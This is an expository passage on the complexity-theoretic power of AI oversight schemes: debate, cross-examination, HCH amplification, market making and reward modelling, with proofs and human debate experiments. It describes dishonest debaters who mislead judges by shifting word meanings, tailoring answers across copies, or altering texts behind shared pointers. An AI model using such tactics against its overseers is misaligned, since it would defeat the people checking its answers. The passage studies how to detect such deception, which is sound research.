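| k, a fixed number | P | ΣₖP |
| polynomial in n | PSPACE | PSPACE |

If P equals NP, the whole hierarchy collapses into P and the difference disappears. Otherwise, even a debate of one statement can decide more than a tree of any fixed depth. A debater can use that statement to present a setting of 100 variables that makes a formula true, whereas a person in a tree has to find the setting by asking questions that other people like them can answer.

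Irving and colleagues use a vacation example to make the same point, that "shallow debate is more powerful than shallow amplification". Suppose there are 1,024 possible destinations, and a person can reliably say which of two is better. In a debate, Alice names the best destination, Bob names the strongest rival he can find, and the judge compares the two. A question tree in which each person compares only two places needs a knockout tournament, with ten rounds and 1,023 comparisons. The number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options, so a tournament among all 2ⁿ settings of n binary variables needs n rounds.

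Irving and colleagues trace the difference to who chooses the subquestions. In amplification, the choice is made by people or by a model that has learned from them. A person may not know which rival to compare with Alaska, or which part of a long argument to doubt. They suggest instead training the questioner as an opponent, to find subquestions that expose inconsistent answers. Debate then loses its advantage, because the questioner plays the same role as Bob.

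The result for fixed depth also depends on the limit on each person's time. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies language models that can call fresh copies of themselves. It limits how much text each copy can hold at once, but not how long it can run. With a polynomial limit on the text, two levels are enough for all of PSPACE. The lower copy works on a long computation until its space is nearly full, then writes a summary of where the computation stands and stops. The upper copy keeps only this summary and starts a new lower copy from it. This cycle can repeat exponentially many times. A person in HCH has only polynomial time, so they could not start that many copies.

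### How short messages can reach EXP

Hubinger published his two proofs about weak HCH, for PSPACE and then for EXP, within days of each other. Both simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. At each step, a rule based on the symbol read and the machine's current state determines which symbol to write, the next state, and whether the head moves one cell left or right. A Turing machine can do anything a computer can, though more slowly.

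*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* gives a PSPACE proof in which each question contains a machine's state and its whole tape. The person who receives the question carries out one step of the computation and passes the updated state and tape to the next person as a new question. The last person sees the machine stop and answers accept or reject, and everyone else passes this answer back. Each person asks at most one question, so the tree is a single line. The line can contain exponentially many people, but the tape has to fit in a message, so the method only works for computations that use polynomial memory.

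In an EXP computation, the tape may be exponentially long, so no message can contain it. But a message can refer to one cell at one step. Even after 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the step number has only 31 digits, and the number of any cell the head could have reached has at most 31.

In Yang and colleagues' version, a person might be asked what symbol is in cell 5 after step 1,000. They first ask where the head was after step 999. If it was somewhere else, cell 5 hasn't changed, so they ask what it contained after step 999 and repeat the answer. If the head was at cell 5, they ask for the machine's state and the symbol in the cell after step 999, then look up what the rule wrote. Questions about the state or the head's position also depend on a few facts about the previous step. At step 0, people can read the answers off the input. The person at the top asks for the state after the last possible step and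 reports whether the machine accepted.

Hubinger had already used this idea in the post where he published the PSPACE proof, to show that another proposal, market making, reaches EXP, but he wasn't yet sure it would carry over to HCH. A reader sketched the argument for HCH in the comments, and Hubinger replied that he was working on a version himself.

The method needs as many levels as the computation has steps, which can be exponentially many. It also repeats a lot of work, because many questions lead back to the same earlier ones. Yang and colleagues bound the number of questions by about 4ᵀ for a computation of T steps. For 100 steps, which a person could do with pencil and paper, the bound is about 10⁶⁰. If the people could look up earlier answers in a shared record, they would have to answer each question only once, but HCH has no such record.

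Chess gives a less mechanical example of a very deep tree with short messages. Someone could ask whether White can force a win from a given position within N moves. The person who receives the question asks the same thing about the position after each legal move, with N − 1 in place of N, and answers yes if at least one reply is yes on White's turn, or if all of them are on Black's. The pieces can stand in at most 13⁶⁴ ways on an ordinary board, so a value of N large enough for any forced win has little more than 70 digits. On an n-by-n board, the number of digits grows roughly with n², so the question stays short while the number of levels can grow exponentially.

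### Why weak HCH can't go beyond EXP

An exponential-time algorithm can find the answer to a question tree of any depth if every message is short and every line of subquestions ends. The algorithm starts with a table that has a blank entry for every possible question. If messages are at most ten bits long, the table has 2,047 entries.

The algorithm goes through the table and runs H on each question. When H asks a subquestion, the algorithm looks up the answer in the table. If that entry is still blank, the algorithm skips the question for now. Otherwise H finishes, and the algorithm records the answer. The first pass fills in the answers to all questions that H can answer without asking subquestions. The next pass adds answers to questions that depend only on those, and so on.

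Every pass fills in at least one entry until no more can be filled, so 2,047 passes are enough. The algorithm runs H at most 2,047 times on each pass, or at most about 4.2 million times in all. If messages can have up to L bits, the number of runs is at most about 4 to the power L + 1. This is exponential in n when L is polynomial in n, and each run of H takes polynomial time, so the problem is in EXP.

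Yang and colleagues apply this argument to systems with several kinds of model, outside tools, and a fixed program that decides which to call and how to combine the results. If each call has the same limit on its text, and the models and tools need no more than exponential time, the whole system still decides only problems in EXP. Replacing the copies of one person in weak HCH with a team of different specialists would therefore not let it decide a larger class of problems.

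The algorithm never fills in a question whose subquestions form a loop. Suppose H answers question A by asking B and repeating the answer, and answers B by asking A and repeating the answer. Both entries stay blank, and either yes for both or no for both would satisfy the equation for M. If H reversed the answer in one of the two cases, no pair of answers would satisfy the equation. The proof doesn't cover strategies like these, so it shows that weak HCH equals EXP only on the assumption that the recursion terminates.

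Board games contain such circles, because players can return to an earlier position. For an experiment with Go on a 4-by-4 board, Yang and colleagues filled in a table of this kind. They began with finished games, where the score shows who won. They then marked a position as a win if some move leads to a loss for the opponent, and as a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent. When they could mark no more positions this way, they counted the rest as draws, since neither player can force an end to the game from there. The limit of N moves in the chess question similarly guarantees that every line of questions ends, even if the pieces keep returning to the same squares.

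HCH therefore equals PSPACE only when its trees have polynomial depth. With that limit, amplification and debate reach the same class. If only the messages are limited, weak HCH reaches EXP, which is probably larger than PSPACE. But this version of HCH may need a line of 2¹⁰⁰ people waiting for one another, while a debate ends after polynomially many statements.

### Pointers to texts too long to send

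Some easy tasks don't fit into short messages. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a survey by the research organisation Ought of ways to arrange such trees, gives the example of sorting a list with a million elements. Nobody in the tree could do this with plain text, because the first person could not receive the list.

A pointer solves this by standing in for a text without showing it. Ought describes a notation in which a person puts parts of a question in square brackets, and the next person sees a pointer in place of each bracketed part. They can open the pointer to read the text or pass it on unread. The text may contain more pointers, so a person can handle a text of any length by opening one small part at a time.

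With pointers, Hubinger's simple line of people can simulate a Turing machine with a tape of any length. The message contains the machine's state, the symbol under the head, and two pointers, one to the tape on each side of the head. Each pointer leads to a note containing the nearest symbol on that side and a pointer to the next note.

Suppose the rule is to write a 1 and move right. The person makes a new note containing the 1 and the old pointer to the left side. A pointer to this note now represents the left side of the tape. They then open the first note on the right. Its symbol is the one now under the head, and its pointer represents the rest of the right side. They pass on the new state, the new symbol and the two new pointers. The step requires reading one note and writing one, even if the tape has 2¹⁰⁰ cells.

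If the machine always stops, the line of people always ends, and the last person knows the answer. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger concludes that strong HCH reaches R, the class of decidable problems. If its recursion always ends, strong HCH can't decide anything more, since a computer with enough memory and time could do the work of everyone in the tree. Some descriptions of strong HCH also let people return to a copy they consulted earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on this.

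The proof assumes a person can handle any pointer in one step. In a real computer, a pointer is an address, and addresses get longer as the number of notes grows. For 2¹⁰⁰ notes, an address needs about 100 bits, which is easy to read. But some decidable problems need far more than exponentially many notes, so the addresses would be too long for a person to read.

A pointer also has to lead to the same text every time. The ideal tree contains only copies of H, who have no reason to cheat. A trained model that replaces the tree might be less reliable, and two debaters who share pointers with a judge would have a reason to change the texts they point to. If someone can change a note after giving out a pointer to it, they can show a 1 to one person and a 0 to another. Each step of the computation can then look right even though the result is wrong. Tamper-proof pointers need storage where models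 can add notes but can't alter old ones, and where every reader sees the same contents.

A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a text, can reveal changes to a note. Anyone who opens the note can recompute its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the pointer. This works well against opponents with limited computing power. But a 256-bit fingerprint has only 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so some different texts must share a fingerprint, and the models in these theorems have unlimited power to search for such texts. The proof therefore needs the storage to be trustworthy.

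Irving has objected to a similar use of pointers in debate because no real computer has an unboundedly large internal state. The objection also applies to strong HCH. With fixed storage, the people can simulate only computations whose tape fits in it. R describes what strong HCH could do if memory were unlimited. Its place above NEXP in Hubinger's list is therefore no evidence that amplification with pointers would beat cross-examination on any real machine.

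### The same recursion in market making and reward modelling

Several other proposals reach the same classes because their judges can set up the same equation. In AI safety via market making, one model predicts what the judge will conclude, and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. Training should settle when no argument can move the prediction. In Hubinger's proof, the judge accepts only arguments that describe one step of a computation and cite the first model's predictions about earlier steps. The predictions about the earliest steps have to be right because the judge can check them directly, and then each later prediction has to be right too, up to the final answer. Market making therefore reaches EXP with plain text and R with pointers.

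In recursive reward modelling, people reward an agent for its behaviour, and other agents help them evaluate it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) compares the version without helpers to NP, since the agent proposes a solution and the user checks it. Each layer of helpers corresponds to another quantifier, so even a shallow version can reach higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy, as debate does. It can do this because the agents search for good proposals instead of imitating a person.

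Hubinger obtained EXP for this method with a different strategy. The judge works out an answer with the agent's help, and rewards the agent more the closer its answer is to the judge's. The agent does best by giving the judge's answer, so M(q) = H(q, M) again, and the proof for HCH applies.

### Whether people would divide questions this way

One reader of Hubinger's proofs found them less convincing than the original proof for debate because "they're simulating Turing machines", which is not how the reader expected any of these methods to work in practice. In the proof for debate, the two sides narrow down a disagreement, which is also the reason to think real debates might favour honesty. In a tree that simulates a Turing machine, one person might look up which symbol a rule writes in cell 5, and nobody in the tree needs to understand the question at the top.

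The objection is weaker for the PSPACE result if we use the tree for quantified formulas, where each person divides a question about all the possibilities into questions about fewer of them. People do the same when they analyse a chess position. The objection is stronger for the EXP and R results, which show that short messages are enough for a very large computation, provided someone has already written the computation as exact rules. Nobody has such rules for deciding whether an economic policy is wise, the kind of question for which Christiano and colleagues proposed amplification.

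Christiano and colleagues' own experiments also used questions with a known way to divide them. One task was to add up the values of a function for all six-bit inputs that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, where a star can be 0 or 1. The sum for this pattern is the sum for 00\*1\*\* plus the sum for 01\*1\*\*, so a person who can add two numbers can always reduce the question to simpler ones. A program, rather than a person, divided the questions in all five tasks. The model learned the tasks almost as quickly as one that saw the correct answers during training. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a question, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for the other model. Christiano and colleagues note that these results don't show whether people can divide interesting real-world questions.

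Language models can learn to carry out such a division when someone supplies it. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to solve logic puzzles written in ordinary language, such as whether five scientists can each join a project or stay out without breaking a list of conditions. The model learned from a standard search procedure, which settles one person's decision and then calls a fresh copy of itself to settle the rest. It answered 98% of easy puzzles and 95% of medium ones correctly. On puzzles with more conditions than any it had trained on, it scored 64%, where guessing would give 50%.

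The experiment with 4-by-4 Go tested whether a model could reproduce each step of the search that proves who wins. When the test searches were much longer than those in training, a model that wrote everything in one continuous text reproduced 1% of them, while a model that called copies of itself reproduced 38.5%. On positions like those in training, no copy had to read more than 54 tokens (words or parts of words), while the continuous version had to read up to 16,356. Short messages therefore helped the model follow a long search, but as in the earlier experiments, it didn't have to discover how to divide the problem.

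For questions that no one knows how to divide, there is little evidence except people's guesses. A reader of *Humans Consulting HCH* asked what would be the hardest problem that could be solved by a tree with ten levels, in which each person has one day and can ask ten subquestions. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion people, who would do three million years of work in total. Christiano guessed that it could roughly get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if the people could use pointers. He added that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked him to describe how the people at each level would typically spend their day.

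## How cross-examining copies of a debater extends debate to NEXP

People can't easily act out a large question tree. As the AI researcher Beth Barnes pointed out in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, a tree with 30 nodes needs 30 people, because no one in it is allowed to see the whole problem. A debate needs only two debaters and a judge.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, describe the debates their team at OpenAI ran with people in late 2019. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but confuse most people. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Both debaters understood the physics. One had to defend the right answer honestly, while the other defended a wrong answer and could mislead. The team wanted judges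 to identify the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

Unstructured debates didn't work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still be the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and then raised a new question. The team responded by making the debaters narrow their dispute round by round to one small claim, as Alice and Bob do when they count primes. This revealed a problem with the meaning of words.

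Another debate was about an iceberg that contains air and floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over the edge. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, because more of the ice is now under water, but it stays the same if the term includes the air. The debater used the first meaning when the opponent disputed the increase, and the second when the opponent disputed the spill.

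The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but each argument was limited to 250 characters, and such explanations didn't reliably work. The judge couldn't rule against anyone who was ambiguous either, because the honest debater couldn't avoid ambiguity in so little space.

### A midpoint that changes after the challenge

The same trick works in the formal model. In the earlier debate about doubling, each step doubles a number and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 1, eight steps give 56, but Alice claims they give 76. Suppose now that the judge can read the whole final number but only one digit of each earlier number. Alice says that the number after four steps ends in 6.

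If Bob disputes the first half, Alice says she meant 16, the result of four steps from 1. If he disputes the second half, she says she meant 36, which leads to 72, 44, 88 and 76. She can defend either half, although no single number fits both.

Bob could avoid this problem by asking for the missing digit before he picks a half, but if the computation's states are longer than the whole debate, he may have far too many digits to ask for. Barnes and colleagues point out that one question can still be enough in the first round. If only one midpoint follows from the start and only one leads to the claimed end, the two midpoints differ in at least one bit, and Bob can ask for that bit.

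After two rounds, however, the states at both ends of the disputed stretch are also vague. Exponentially many versions of the midpoint may fit the first half, and exponentially many others the second. Bob then can't work out which half to dispute by asking only polynomially many questions. A reader of the post compared a similar trick to a guessing game in which a player who is supposed to stick to one word keeps switching to another that fits all the answers so far.

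Ordinary debate can't go beyond PSPACE, and Barnes and colleagues expect this limit to show up in practice as this kind of ambiguity. A computation that needs more than polynomial memory has states that no debater can fully describe to the judge.

### Questioning a copy that has seen nothing since

Cross-examination stops Alice from changing what she meant in response to Bob's challenge. Bob picks one of her earlier statements and questions a copy of her from just after she made it. The copy doesn't know what Bob later disputed or how other copies have answered. Bob can then quote the question and answer to the judge.

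The team's rules allow up to 200 characters each for the question and the answer. A debater can ask the same question a moderate number of times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to quote. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends time only on the quoted exchanges. Copying a language model is easy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that querying the same model with the messages in question removed from its input is enough.

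In the doubling debate, Bob takes a copy of Alice from the moment she said "ends in 6" and asks it for the other digit. If the copy says 1, Alice is committed to 16, and Bob disputes the second half. If it says 3, she is committed to 36, and he disputes the first half. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers both the ice and the air or only the ice. If it covers only the ice, an increase doesn't show that the water will spill. If it covers both, the claim that the iceberg sinks lower is wrong, because the air escapes instead of sinking.

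Bob can treat a long computation in the same way. At the start of the debate, a copy of Alice could answer any question of the form "What is bit 7 of the state after step 1,000?" Her answers to these questions would form a complete, unwritten record of the computation. If the claimed result is false, the record must contain a wrong step. Bob knows how Alice would answer, so in each round he picks a half of the remaining steps in which her record is wrong, until one step is left. If Alice then sticks to her record, the judge sees that the step breaks the computation's rules. If she departs from it, Bob quotes a contradicting answer from a copy of her at the start of the debate.

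Barnes told AXRP that saving earlier copies of a debater was one of the things that made debate seem much more promising to her, because it forces the debater to have a consistent story. Her team reported that it also seemed to help in the physics debates. They based this on several examples rather than a count of correct verdicts, so it is weak evidence that judges with no knowledge of physics would reach the 90% target.

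Some papers use "cross-examination" differently. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), for example, it means that one debater carries out a whole computation and the other challenges a single step, which is then checked.

### A satisfying assignment that nobody writes down

Barnes and colleagues state that cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. We can use Succinct-SAT to prove that it reaches NEXP. In this problem, the formula is too long to write out, and a small circuit supplies any clause given its number. We can assume each clause contains three variables. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ variables, so a variable's number takes 100 bits. The debate then has four steps.

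1. Alice claims that some assignment of true and false satisfies the whole formula. The judge saves copies of her at this point.
2. Bob gives the number of one clause.
3. The judge runs the circuit to see the clause, and asks three copies of Alice for the value of one variable each. Each copy sees the number of its variable and nothing else.
4. The judge puts the three values into the clause and rules for Alice if it comes out true.

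The copies all start from the same state, so if Alice doesn't use chance, they all give the same answer to the same question. Her answers therefore amount to a table with one entry per variable. If the formula is satisfiable, Alice can answer from a table that satisfies it, and she wins whichever clause Bob names. If it is unsatisfiable, every table makes at least one clause false, so Bob wins by working out her table and naming such a clause.

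The judge runs one small circuit and reads three bits. Succinct-SAT is complete for NEXP, so debate with cross-examination can decide every problem in that class.

The debate has the same "there exists, for all" pattern as the two-statement debates in Σ₂P, since Alice claims that there is a table that makes every clause true. In Σ₂P, Alice has to state the object she claims exists, so it can't be longer than the judge can read. Here the table has 2¹⁰⁰ entries and exists only as the answers that copies of Alice would give if asked.

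### How Alice escapes if the copies know too much

A small formula shows why each copy must see only one variable. The formula has three variables, x, y and z, and consists of all eight clauses that contain each variable either plain or with "not" in front. No assignment satisfies all eight. For example, if all three variables are true, the clause "not x or not y or not z" is false.

Suppose Alice's table makes all three variables true and Bob names that clause. Three separate copies each answer "true", so the clause is false and Bob wins. But if one of the copies sees the whole clause, it can answer "false" for its own variable, which makes the clause true. This works for any false clause, because changing one variable is enough to make it true. Alice would then win every debate, whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

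The judge must also hide from the copies the order in which it consults them. Suppose the formula requires each of the pairs x and y, y and z, and z and x to differ, which is impossible because two of three true-or-false values always match. Bob names a pair, and the judge asks one copy about the first variable and another about the second. If the copies know their positions, the first can always answer "true" and the second "false". They then pass the test for every pair, although no single table of values could. The judge therefore has to word the question identically for every copy. Different provers could never be in the same state, so a system that uses several of them needs additional checks that their answers agree.

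### Answers given at random

Alice could try to do without a table by having each copy answer with a coin toss. The judge can expose this by asking several copies the same question. If the coin is fair, ten copies all give the same answer with probability 2/2¹⁰, or 1 in 512, so asking ten copies reveals a contradiction 99.8% of the time.

If the copies answer "true" 99% of the time, asking ten of them about the same variable reveals a contradiction in only about one debate in ten. But their answers are then nearly fixed, which Bob can exploit. He builds a table from Alice's more likely answer for each variable and names a clause that the table makes false. The judge asks ten copies about each of the clause's three variables, rules against Alice if the copies disagree about any variable, and otherwise checks the clause with the agreed values.

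When the formula is unsatisfiable, Alice's best strategy against this is to toss a fair coin for one variable in the clause and give fixed answers for the others. All ten copies must then get the value that satisfies the clause, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

An honest Alice also needs to settle on one satisfying assignment before the judge makes the copies. The earlier ring of 2¹⁰⁰ variables, in which neighbours must differ, has two satisfying assignments, one starting with true and the other with false. If each copy chose between them independently, two copies asked about neighbouring variables would give matching values half the time, and Alice would lose although she was right. She can prevent this by, for instance, always using the assignment that starts with true.

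This proof depends on a judge who punishes every inconsistency. In the physics debates, the judges assumed that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so anyone caught in a lie should lose. That rule is reasonable for true-or-false variables, where it is clear whether two answers agree. With ordinary questions, two copies of a debater might say "dog" and "canine", and the judge has to decide whether the difference matters.

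### Why questioning one side goes no further than NEXP

Suppose the judge can question copies of Alice but not of Bob. Then no strategy for the judge can take the debate beyond NEXP.

Alice's whole strategy can be written as a table that lists what she would say after every possible exchange, and how a copy of her from each moment would answer every possible question. Exchanges and questions have polynomial length, so the table is exponentially long. For example, if none is longer than 1,000 bits, there are at most about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of each.

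An algorithm can check in exponential time whether this strategy always wins. It goes through everything Bob could say, looks up Alice's replies in the table, and runs the judge on each complete debate. If Alice wins them all, the table proves that the answer is yes. If the answer is no, Bob can beat every strategy, so no table passes the check. Every yes-answer therefore has a proof that can be checked in exponential time, which is the definition of NEXP.

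The check is possible because Bob remembers the whole debate, so the checker can explore his options one line at a time. If the judge could also question copies of Bob, Bob would have a table too, and the checker would have to consider every table he might have. Even with ten-bit questions and yes-or-no answers, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such tables. Going through them all would take doubly exponential time.

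### What changes when the judge can question both sides

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define cross-examination so that the judge and both debaters can question copies of either debater. This adds at least coNEXP, the class of NEXP problems with yes and no swapped. In these problems, every no-answer has an exponentially long proof. An example is deciding whether a formula too long to write out is unsatisfiable.

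Alice always argues for yes, so in this debate she says that no assignment satisfies the formula, and Bob says that one does. They swap roles, so Alice names a clause and the judge asks three copies of Bob for the values of its variables. Bob can force a win exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the debate gives the right answer.

A debate can also combine the two kinds of questioning. Suppose Alice claims that formula F is satisfiable and formula G is not. Bob has to say which part he disputes. If he disputes the claim about F, he names a clause of F and the judge questions Alice's copies. If he disputes the claim about G, Alice names a clause of G and the judge questions Bob's copies.

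Complexity theorists believe that NEXP and coNEXP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do, debate with cross-examination of both sides decides problems outside NEXP. This fits with *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, which gives NEXP only as a lower bound for debate with cross-examination. The exact class lies between NEXP and an upper bound that follows from the two tables. Alice can force a win if there is a table for her that beats all tables for Bob, which is an exponentially large version of the "there is, for all" pattern of Σ₂P.

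### Games between players who forget

Complexity theorists had studied a very similar game 25 years earlier. In *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) considered two players with unlimited computing power who argue for opposite answers before a polynomial-time referee. They asked how the class of problems the referee can decide changes when the players can't see or remember everything.

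A player has imperfect recall if they must sometimes move without knowing what they did or heard before. A player who forgets each question before hearing the next is in the same position as a series of fresh copies. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) surveys the results, which are restated here with Alice as the player who argues for yes.

| What the players know | Class |
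|---|---|
| both see and remember everything | PSPACE |
| both see only part of the play, but remember all they have seen | EXP |
| Alice forgets, Bob does not | NEXP |
| Bob forgets, Alice does not | coNEXP |

The second row shows that hiding information alone does not reach NEXP unless EXP = NEXP. If Alice can't hear Bob but remembers the judge's questions, then by the third variable she knows the whole clause and can choose her last answer to satisfy it. For games in which both players forget, Feigenbaum reports an "almost-tight" characterisation. She also remarks that no set of games with hidden information matches a class as robustly as ordinary debate matches PSPACE. Small changes to what players know or remember can move these games to a different class, whereas debate still matches PSPACE if, for example, one player moves at random or the referee reads only a few bits.

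Unlike cross-examination, her games let each player use a mixed strategy, choosing a complete plan at random before the game and then following it. The opponent may know the odds but not which plan was chosen. In the Succinct-SAT debate, Alice could choose a whole table at random, and all her copies would answer from it. They would never contradict one another, so asking ten copies the same question would reveal nothing.

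Suppose 2¹⁰⁰ + 1 binary variables form a ring in which neighbours must differ. Because the number of variables is odd, the values can't alternate all the way round, so any table of values has at least one pair of neighbours that match. Alice can put a single matching pair anywhere she likes. If Bob knows her table, he can name that pair and win, but if he has to guess, he finds it about once in 10³⁰ debates.

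Feigenbaum describes two standards for deciding a problem. Under the exact one, Alice must win at least half the time when the answer is yes and less than half the time when it is no, however small the difference. The ring debate meets this standard if the judge first tosses a fair coin and rules against Alice on tails. She then wins exactly half the time if the ring has an even number of variables, and slightly less if it has an odd number, though the difference is too small to detect in any realistic number of debates.

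The class is still NEXP under the stricter standard, which requires Alice to win at least two-thirds of the time when the answer is yes and at most a third of the time when it is no. To meet this standard, the judge can make Alice encode her table so that one wrong entry forces errors in many places, where random checks will find them. A verifier who questions several separate provers reaches NEXP in the same way.

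### Whether Bob can know what Alice would say

The simpler proof for cross-examination avoids such encodings by assuming that Bob knows Alice's table. Under the definition of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, he could learn it by questioning her copies himself, because with unlimited computing power he can ask about all 2¹⁰⁰ + 1 variables. Under the team's rules for people, however, he can put a question to about ten copies.

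Barnes and colleagues instead assume that each debater knows everything the other knows, because both are copies of one model. This includes how the other will answer a question, or how likely each answer is if the other chooses randomly. A reader objected that copies of one person wouldn't necessarily know this. If two copies each had to solve a different puzzle as fast as possible, each would concentrate on its own and learn little about the other's. Developers might get closer to the assumption by running the two debaters as separate outputs of one network, so that they share its internal state as well as its training.

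Even if Bob can see Alice's whole table, he must still find the false clause among an exponential number. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that the physics debates soon produced arguments too long or confusing for either debater to find the mistake. Cross-examination makes Alice's position definite, but it doesn't give Bob the computing power to search it. Later researchers designed a form of debate that handles some of these arguments, but it leaves out counterarguments. The UK government's AI Security Institute lists as an open problem whether this form can include counterarguments and cross-examination and still handle those arguments.

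### A game that may have no stable outcome

Under these rules, a dishonest Alice also wants her copies to agree with one another, so that Bob can't quote a contradiction, but to be unpredictable to Bob. Barnes and colleagues thought that the resulting game probably has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two debaters use, at least one of them would gain by changing. They feared that this could make training unstable.

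Their example is rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of one another. Teammates must play the same move or their team loses, and they have no secret way to agree on one. If a team always plays rock, the other team will predict this and play paper. If teammates each choose at random, they match only a third of the time.

This game has no equilibrium. Against any fixed strategy, a team does best by choosing a single move, since mixing moves risks a mismatch and gains nothing. But every move loses to some other move, so at least one team always has a reason to change its strategy.

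If the teammates could secretly roll a die together, they could both play the result, and the other team could do no better than break even on average. The mixed strategies in Feigenbaum's games work like this die. They restore the equilibrium, but they also make Alice harder for Bob to predict, which lets her hide a single matching pair in the ring.

The problem does not arise in the Succinct-SAT debate if Bob can question as many copies as he likes. If the formula is satisfiable, Alice has a table that wins against every Bob. If it is unsatisfiable, Bob can read her table and name a clause that it makes false, which beats almost any Alice, even one who tosses coins, so neither side needs to surprise the other. The problem does arise in debates where Bob can ask only a few questions and has to predict the rest.

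### Substitutes for copies of a person

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues designed two sets of rules meant to have the same effect.

Under rules called good-faith backtracking, a debater who gets an unexpected answer to a cross-examination question can send the debate back to the round the question was about. The opponent confirms the answer, and the debate continues from there, with the questioner free to choose different moves. If a debate reaches the end without going back, both sides were able to predict every answer they wanted to use, so it is as if they had committed to those answers in advance. The rules work only if both debaters cooperate, because a losing debater could go back again and again, and the debate might take exponentially long.

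The other set of rules uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside, and both write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning to suit the moment, she can challenge his answer. Bob's partner then reads the debate and the notes up to the point the question was about, and answers the same question. Alice's partner reads everything, sees both answers without names, and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins. If Bob adapted his answer to later events, it should look different from the answer of his partner, who never saw them.

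Barnes and colleagues had not tested the team version, and a reader soon found a flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should always challenge. A second reader, who considered this flaw fatal, suggested allowing only yes-or-no questions and letting Alice win outright if Bob and his partner disagree. But the same reader pointed out that Alice could then ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest people would be quite likely to answer differently.

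## Why these results use two competing debaters and not a single prover

Debate and cross-examination both rely on an opponent who wants to expose every lie. Complexity theorists have known since about 1990 that a single prover, with no opponent, can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true PSPACE claim and has almost no chance of convincing the judge of a false one. But this method treats the whole problem as algebra, and human judgement doesn't come in algebraic form. Otherwise it would look like a better basis for supervising AI, because it works even if the prover is dishonest.

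In an interactive proof, the prover has unlimited computing power and the judge (the "verifier" in this literature) can toss coins. Some prover must be able to make the judge accept a true claim with probability above 2/3, and no prover may make the judge accept a false claim with probability 1/3 or more. Repeating the proof and taking the majority verdict can make errors arbitrarily rare. IP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have such proofs.

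*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) gives an example that shows why coins help. A prover claims that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The judge secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, the prover can always tell. If one is just a relabelling of the other, the shuffled copy contains no clue, so the prover has to guess. It would guess correctly 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts.

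IP can't go beyond PSPACE, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can compute the best prover's chance of convincing the judge. It uses the same branch-by-branch search that works for debate, averaging over the judge's coin tosses. Adi Shamir proved the surprising result that IP reaches all of PSPACE, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan.

### Sum-check in numbers

The proof turns formulas into polynomials. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. These expressions give the right values when x and y are 0 or 1, but x and y can also be other numbers. To keep the numbers small, all arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime, a system called a finite field. With the prime 101, the only numbers are 0 to 100.

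Suppose a prover claims that all four settings of x and y make "x or y" true, when only three do. The judge asks for an expression in x for how many values of y make the formula true. The correct expression is 1 + x, which gives 1 when x is false and 2 when x is true. These add up to 3, but the prover has claimed 4, so it sends 1 + 2x instead, which gives 1 and 3 and adds up to 4.

The judge now picks a random number for x, say 37. The prover's summary gives 75, and the true one gives 38. The prover must next send an expression for how the formula depends on y when x is 37, and the expression's values at y = 0 and y = 1 must add up to 75. The prover sends 37 + y. The judge picks 58 for y and works out x + y − xy without help.

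| Stage | The prover sends | Value the prover is committed to | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| opening claim | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| judge picks x = 37 | 1 + 2x | 75 | 38 |
| judge picks y = 58 | 37 + y | 95 | 70 |

The last two values differ, so the judge rejects the claim. The prover would have escaped detection if a random number had fallen where the prover's false line crosses the true one. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the probability of this is at most 1/101 in each round, or about 2% overall.

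This procedure, known as sum-check, works just as well for large formulas. With 100 variables, 1,000 clauses and a prime slightly above 2¹⁰⁰, each summary is a polynomial of degree at most 1,000. Two different polynomials of that degree agree at no more than 1,000 points, so over 100 rounds a lying prover escapes detection with probability less than 1 in 10²⁵.

For TQBF, the protocol multiplies the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 for each "for all" variable instead of adding them, and combines them as an "or" for each "there is" variable. Each quantifier can double the polynomial's degree, so the full protocol needs extra steps to keep the degree low.

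In the debate about prime numbers, a judge who chose halves at random would almost never find the one false claim, so Bob had to choose. Sum-check doesn't need Bob, because a claim that is wrong about one setting of zeros and ones leads to polynomials that are wrong at almost every point of the field. The judge will probably find the error by checking a random point.

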